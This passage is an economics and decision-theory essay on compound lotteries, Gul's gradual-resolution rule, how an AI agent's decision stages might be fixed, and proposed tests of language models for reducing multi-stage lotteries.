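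In other experiments people choose how to learn a result that they can't affect. Nielsen (2020), in *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, found that subjects would pay to wait when the uncertainty took the form of a compound lottery, with the outcome still to be decided, but would pay to know sooner when the outcome was already fixed. If one person had both preferences, a trader who could switch between the two presentations could charge for bringing the news forward and again for putting it off. Nielsen found no aversion to gradual resolution in either case.

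In *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains*, Lee, Ngangoue and Schotter (2024) tested 200 people with sets of three cards. Each set showed either amounts of money, such as 40, 60 and 80 credits, or chances of winning 100 credits, such as 40%, 60% and 80%. The last card left determined the payoff. Subjects could have the computer remove two cards at once, or remove one and then another 15 seconds later.

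Subjects chose the gradual method 76.2% of the time with money on the cards and 44.3% of the time with probabilities. About 43% of subjects reversed their usual choice between the two versions. Under Gul's rule with b = 1, removing both cards at once has the higher value in either version. For the 40, 60 and 80 credits, the value is 55 for one stage and 53.3 for two.

Lee and colleagues suggest that people value the random process that will determine their payoff, and like to keep alive the hope of a better one. When the best card was already gone, subjects were more likely to choose to resolve the remaining uncertainty at once. The two versions have the same average payout but different odds, so the reversal isn't a pure case of re-staging. But it shows that a preference about stages can depend on what the stages resolve.

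Faruk Gul, who proposed the rule in the running example, also found that some people like to get news gradually. In *The Thrill of Gradual Learning* (Gul, Natenzon and colleagues, 2020), 125 students each picked one of three boxes, one of which contained $10. They could have their own box opened first, or have the other two opened first, a minute apart. If the first of those two is empty, the student's chance of winning rises from a third to a half. 59.2% of students chose this second method, but only 40% did when two of the boxes contained $10. In each version, about a third of the students wouldn't switch methods even for 50 cents.

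A trader could run the cycle in reverse on someone with this preference by charging for a gradual result and then secretly merging the stages. The larger problem for a designer is that Gul's rule with a positive b would misrepresent many of the people the machine was meant to serve.

### What tests on language models would have to show

No published experiment appears to have compared a language model's price for a compound lottery with its price for the equivalent one-stage lottery. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, but not reduction. *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2* (2023) offered ChatGPT pairs of bets with one prize in common, such as an even chance of a watch or a computer against an even chance of an egg or a computer. Each bet had only one stage, so this too tested independence, not reduction. *The Innate Economic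 Preferences of Language Models* (2026) checks whether a model's choice depends on the label attached to an option, which is closer to changing the option's description than its stages.

Researchers have built profitable trades against models. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Chadwick and colleagues that constructed Dutch books from incoherent probabilities and money pumps from circular preferences. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns, then computed the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. Irrelevant details in the question could increase this profit about tenfold. But a recursive agent with coherent probabilities would pass this test, because it gives the ticket a 20% chance of winning in every version and changes only the price it will pay.

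In the nearest experiment, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 models the same gambles either as stated probabilities or as lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Among the leading commercial models, those trained for mathematical reasoning mostly chose the higher average payoff, and their choices changed only moderately between the two formats. The choices of conversational models changed much more, as did those of most open models, including ones trained to reason. A list of past payoffs gives only an estimate of the probabilities, so some change may be reasonable.

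Training seems to matter as well as size. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that, among older models, larger and more advanced ones gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of six questions, and the earlier Claude 2 to one.

A direct test would offer the model three versions of the ticket and ask for its lowest selling price for each. The model should have nothing to decide between messages, so that early news has no practical use. The table shows the prices that three kinds of agent would give, with b = 1 for the two that use Gul's rule.

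| Description | Delivery | Expected utility (linear) | Stages follow messages | Stages follow the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 20% draw | One message | 800 | 444 | 444 |
| A 25% draw, then an 80% draw | One message | 800 | 444 | 381 |
| A 25% draw, then an 80% draw | Two messages | 800 | 381 | 381 |

The experimenters should also ask the model for the overall chance of winning in each version. If it gives 23% in one and 20% in another, it has made an arithmetic mistake, which could explain a difference in price even if the model has no preference about stages.

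Each question should be asked in a separate conversation. *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) took a related problem into account in its experiment on people. Experimenters often ask for many choices and then pay for one at random, which makes every choice part of a larger compound lottery.

*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) suggests a way to measure the result. It relaxes the reduction axiom so that a small change in the probabilities can make up for any failure to reduce a compound lottery. An agent that values the two-stage ticket at 381 would put the same value on a single draw with a 17.4% chance of 4000, so its error is 2.6 percentage points. This measure would allow comparisons between models with different attitudes to risk.

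A second experiment could run the trade. The model would pay to get a result in a single message, the trader would split the result again before any news arrived, and the model would receive the same offer with the earlier rounds still in its context. If the model had a stable preference about stages and understood the pattern, it would stop paying once it expected the split. If it kept paying, the trader could take its money every round, and the payments could no longer be defended as buying something the model preferred.

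## Whether a designer can fix the stages on principle

If a designer fixes a recursive agent's stages and nobody can move them, no trader can run the re-staging cycle on it. Critics and defenders of such agents can agree on this and still disagree about whether there is a good reason to put the stages in one place rather than another. Without such a reason, the agent's prices are arbitrary, even if traders can't exploit them.

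### Four tests for a staging rule

A staging rule determines when one stage ends and the next begins. Dividing one stage into two should change values only a little, because no designer will draw every boundary perfectly. An outsider, such as an auditor or a trading partner, should be able to work out the stages from records. No one, including the agent, should be able to move the stages for gain. The stages should not change when the agent gets a faster processor or a new tokenizer, or computes for longer.

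The table applies these tests to five rules. Like the worked examples with tickets, it assumes an agent that uses Gul's rule with b = 1 and linear utility.

| A stage ends at | Small refinements change little? | Outsiders can check? | Hard to manipulate? | Survives upgrades? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each clock tick | Only with scaling | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Each declared interface event | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
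| Each point where the agent can act | No | Partly | No | No |
| Each completed computation | No | Rarely | No | No |
| The end of the whole episode | Yes, within the episode | Yes, with a log | Partly | Mostly |

### Clocks and messages

Under a clock rule, the agent revalues its position at fixed times, such as once a second, and everything it has learned since the last tick forms one stage. Adding a tick between the two readings of the earlier sensor ticket lowers the ticket's value from 1/7 to 1/9, or by 22%. If b shrinks with the length of the step, as in the method of Lakshmanan and Pichler, the extra tick instead raises the value from 1/7 to 0.146, or by only 2%. But no single scaling suits both steady fluctuations and sudden breakdowns.

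Anyone with a time-stamped log can check the ticks, and the agent can't move them. A sender can still push a message past a tick by delaying it a few milliseconds. With a faster processor, outside messages fall between the same ticks as before, but the machine's own results are grouped differently because more calculations finish between ticks.

A designer could instead publish a list of message types, such as a complete reply from a delivery company's system, and end a stage only when one of these arrives. Packets, tokens and subroutines wouldn't count. Both sides can keep copies of the messages, so the stages are easy to check. They also stay the same when the agent is upgraded, since neither a new tokenizer nor longer thinking changes what the delivery company sends.

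This rule is less stable. Splitting one declared message into two has the same effect as adding a tick without scaling b, and a message has no natural length by which to scale b. A sender can send two short reports instead of one long one, and an agent can ask for two results in a single request. The specification could allow only one report per parcel per day, but the stages would then depend partly on a clock.

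### Points at which the agent can act

An agent revalues its position in order to choose, so a new valuation has no practical use while the agent can only wait. This suggests ending a stage only when the agent can act. The rule also fits the finding by Schwaiger and colleagues that investors respond mainly to how often they can revise their investments. Under this rule, the agent is no longer averse to the free prime screen, and it values the 20% chance of 4000 at 444 however many packets deliver the result, as long as it has nothing to decide between packets.

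Suppose the machine has a button that does nothing. If the agent may press it between the two packets, the agent can act then, so the rule adds a stage and the ticket's value falls by 63 to 381. The designer could exclude this button by counting only actions with consequences, but that would still count a second button that pays a trader 1 to take the ticket away. No agent that prefers more money would press the second button, yet its presence lowers the ticket's value by the same amount.

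The designer could then count a point as a stage only if the agent would use the action there. This rule is circular, because what the agent would do can depend on where the stages are. Suppose a trader will offer 3000 for the ticket if it passes the 25% draw. If the offer doesn't mark a stage, the agent compares complete plans at the start. Keeping the ticket is worth 444 and selling it is worth 429, so the agent doesn't use the offer. If the offer does mark a stage, the agent revalues the ticket at 2667 after the draw and sells. Both answers are consistent with the rule, so it can't determine whether the offer marks a stage.

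The agent's control over its own calculations adds many more stages. Suppose a program works out nine yes-or-no results, which settle a ticket by majority like the earlier nine coins. The ticket is worth 0.333 if the program always runs to the end, but 0.145 if the agent may stop it after any result, because every result then becomes a stage. Adding an interrupt, which engineers usually regard as a safety feature, therefore cuts the ticket's value by more than half, even though the agent has no reason to use it. A language model that can end its reply after any token has a stage at every token, so the choice of tokenizer matters again.

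An auditor can see the external offers and buttons, but not every point where a program could have stopped. Anyone who can make the agent an offer can add a stage, and the agent can remove one by committing in advance. Faster hardware gives the agent more chances to act each second.

### Computations and whole episodes

Ending a stage at each completed computation has most of the same problems and is less well justified. Merging two functions can change a ticket's value, as the prime screen showed. An outsider could check the stages only with the source code and a full trace of the run, which a language model's written reasoning may not provide. The agent can regroup its stages by choosing what to compute and in what order. Thinking longer also adds stages, because it adds computations.

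Treating the whole episode as one stage works much better. No division inside the episode changes any value, and an outsider can check the boundary using a log of the start and end. Changing the tokenizer or processor does not affect a policy the agent has already chosen.

The weak point is where an episode starts. Suppose the machine has planned to keep the 20% ticket and refuse the trader's 3000. The ticket passes the first draw, but then the machine crashes and restarts without its stored valuation. It begins a new episode, values the ticket at 2667 and sells. The ticket now pays 3200 on average, so a trader who can force a restart profits from it. Longer thinking can also move the start, as when a machine runs the prime screen before it chooses a policy. An agent meant to run indefinitely has no last stage.

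### Scaling needs a unit

Scaling b makes a clock rule more stable, but the designer must first decide how to measure the length of a stage. Lakshmanan and Pichler use time, but a machine could also count the bits it receives or the operations it performs.

Suppose the machine receives two bits and performs a billion operations in a 100-second session. One bit is fair and decides a prize of 1. It arrives a second after the previous message and takes 900 million operations to decrypt. Suppose also that the agent lowers the chance of a win from one half by 1/6 times the square root of the stage's share of the session. This matches b = 1 for a stage that fills the whole session.

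| Unit | Stage's share of the session | Value of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 1% | 0.483 |
| Bits | 50% | 0.382 |
| Operations | 90% | 0.342 |

Offered a sure 0.4 for the ticket, the agent refuses if it counts seconds and sells if it counts bits or operations. The designer could recalibrate the three measures to give the same answer for this ticket, but they would then give different answers for a ticket whose message was slow to arrive and easy to decode. Upgrades also affect each measure differently. A faster processor shortens the time between computed results, and a better algorithm reduces the number of operations. If bits measure information, a machine that predicts its inputs better gets fewer bits from the same message.

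Economists face a related choice in theories of ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Epstein and Schneider (2010), in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets*, describe the smooth ambiguity model, in which an agent averages over several possible sets of odds and dislikes the spread between them. They report Skiadas's result that, in standard continuous-time settings, this dislike has no effect in the limit if its strength stays fixed as the time steps shrink. Gul's rule has the opposite problem, because its penalty for steady fluctuations grows without limit.

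A modeller could increase ambiguity aversion as the steps get shorter, but Epstein and Schneider note that keeping it fixed seems unavoidable for anyone who wants to measure it in one setting and apply it in another. The same difficulty applies to b. An estimate of b from single coin tosses can't be applied to a stream of sensor readings until someone decides how much time one toss represents.

### Which fact comes first

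Economists have argued over fixed stages most directly in the theory of ambiguity. Epstein and Schneider's *Recursive multiple-priors* (2003) studies an agent that holds a set of probability distributions and values each bet by its average payoff under the least favourable one. In their example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown proportion. The agent's probabilities of drawing blue range from 1/6 to 1/2.

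One bet pays 1 on red or green, and the other pays 1 on blue or green. Evaluated in a single stage, they are worth 1/2 and 2/3, so the agent prefers the bet on blue or green, whose odds it knows exactly. The table shows the bets' values under recursive evaluation if the agent first learns one fact about the ball.

| First message | Bet on red or green | Bet on blue or green |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.667 |
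| Whether the ball is red | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Whether the ball is green | 0.500 | 0.444 |

If the agent learns that the ball isn't green, the chance of red is at least 0.4 and the chance of blue is at least 1/3, so the bet on red or green is worth more. If the ball is green, both bets pay. A consistent agent must therefore prefer the bet on red or green from the start, which reverses its one-stage choice. Epstein and Schneider accept that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in cases like this.

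The reversal occurs because recursive evaluation uses the least favourable odds at each stage separately. It can combine the chance of the first message from one distribution with the later chances from another. A set of distributions is rectangular if it contains every such combination. For agents of this kind, Epstein and Schneider prove that preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular and the agent updates each distribution in it by Bayes's rule.

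Rectangularity depends on the filtration, which they describe as "given and fixed throughout". The agent's original set is rectangular if the first message concerns red, but not if it concerns green. They argue that many economic models avoid the problem because they start from beliefs about the next step. In a random walk, for example, an agent may know only that the chance that the next move is upward lies within some range. Applying that range at every step produces a rectangular set.

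Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, reject this kind of defence. They argue that a sensible theory of updating shouldn't cover only the situations where it gives the desired results and ignore slight changes in the information structure (quoted in Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2020, *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*). They also object that treating ambiguity aversion as rational leads to behaviour most economists would consider absurd, such as avoiding information.

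Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, replied that many of their key arguments don't apply to some newer models. Recursive models, for instance, keep both dynamic consistency and choices that depend only on what can still happen. That answers the charge of inconsistency within a given filtration, but the objection about changes in the information structure still applies to a machine whose sender can decide whether to report first on red or on green.

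Ceron and Vergopoulos offer a principled way to choose the set of distributions once the filtration is fixed. The agent starts with the distributions that fit its hard evidence and enlarges them to the smallest rectangular set. In their example, an urn holds 100 balls, with as many red as yellow and as many blue as pink, so a bet that pays 1 on blue or yellow has a known one-half chance of winning. Suppose the first message reveals only whether the drawn ball is in the red and blue group or the yellow and pink group. After either message, the chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1, so the enlarged set makes the agent value the bet at 0 from the start. If the message instead separated red and yellow from blue and pink, the chance would stay at one half and the bet would be worth 1/2.

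### Looking for a reason in what the agent expects

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, proposes a reason for preferring one filtration to another. Consistency concerns plans, so it should apply to the messages the agent expects she might receive, not to a tree drawn by a theorist. In Hill's example, an investor knows the chance that a drug trial will give a regular result, but not how the remaining chance divides between good and bad results. The usual argument against her assumes that the company will report only whether the result is bad, but she might think it could also publish everything or nothing. Her preferences may conflict with the theorist's tree only because she is using a different one.

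This reason excludes stages that exist only because an engineer represented one random draw as two branches. It is less useful for messages that actually arrive, because Hill's model has only two dates, now and later, and doesn't determine how to group several messages that come in between. A designer can also shape what a machine expects, so the reason counts only if those expectations come from evidence about the machine's surroundings.

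*Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, by Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026), supplies a test for a proposed filtration. Leaving aside discounting and payments along the way, their condition is

*I*₀(*X*) = *I*₁(*I*₀(*X* | first shock)),

where *I*₀ values a whole prospect at once and *I*₁ is a one-step rule. They call this generalized rectangularity, since it extends Epstein and Schneider's condition to other kinds of valuation. An experimenter can work out *I*₀ from someone's choices and then check whether any *I*₁ satisfies the equation for every prospect. If one does, the preferences are dynamically consistent. When the agent learns as it goes, the single equation becomes a separate one for each possible history.

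Gul's rule, applied once to the final probabilities, fails this test. The ticket that pays only if both readings succeed is worth 1/7 at the start and either 1/3 or 0 after the first reading. A second ticket pays a sure 1/3 if the first reading is 1 and nothing otherwise. It has the same possible values after that reading, but is worth 1/9 at the start. No one-step rule can assign both 1/7 and 1/9 to the same even chance of 1/3.

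The test takes the sequence of shocks as given. In the urn with 30 red balls, the agent's original valuation passes if the news about red comes first and fails if the news about green does. A designer who trusted that valuation would have reason to ask for the news about red first, but the sender might not agree.

### Agents that change their own stages

A well-chosen rule may not last if the agent can alter its own stages. Suppose a stage ends when the program reads a packet. An agent that values the two-packet ticket at 381 can store the first packet unread in a buffer, read both together and value the ticket at 444. It would pay up to 63 for the buffer. In the earlier bet on eight sensor readings, it would pay about 1.81, nearly half the bet's average payout, to get the readings in one batch instead of one at a time.

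Buffering can also make the agent ignore useful news. Suppose reading the first packet at once would let the agent cancel a reservation and save 70 whenever the ticket fails the 25% draw. The agent values the whole position at 441 if it reads the packet at once and at 444 if it waits for the second packet, so it waits and gives up an average saving of 52.5. Hill defends ambiguity-averse agents against a similar charge by showing that they turn down information only if it would compromise other information they expected to receive. That defence doesn't apply to the buffering agent, because reading the first packet has no effect on the second.

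A designer can remove this incentive by ending the stage when the packet reaches the interface, whether or not the program has read it. But the agent could still pay the sender to combine the packets, or ask another company to collect the messages and forward one result. Even if the designer forbade each method in turn, the agent would still have a reason to look for another.

An agent that found enough of these methods would take in news only when using it was worth more than the gradual resolution premium, or when the episode ended. It would end up close to one-stage evaluation, though less reliably than if the designer had chosen whole-policy evaluation. With a negative b, the agent would instead come to ask for its news in as many pieces as possible.

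### A fixed convention and a justified one

Suppose a designer declares that a stage ends every day at noon. If one packet arrives at 11:59 and the other at 12:01, delaying the first by two minutes raises the ticket's value by 63. The designer can cite the published rule to explain the difference, but the agent's willingness to pay 63 for the delay is no better justified than the choice of noon.

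A designer who has a reason for the rule can also work out which changes should move the stages. For example, when the investment program acts for a client who dislikes gradual news, its stages follow the client's reports. The stages should change if the client switches from quarterly to monthly reports, but not if the firm replaces its servers or starts checking prices every second, because those changes don't affect how the client experiences the news.
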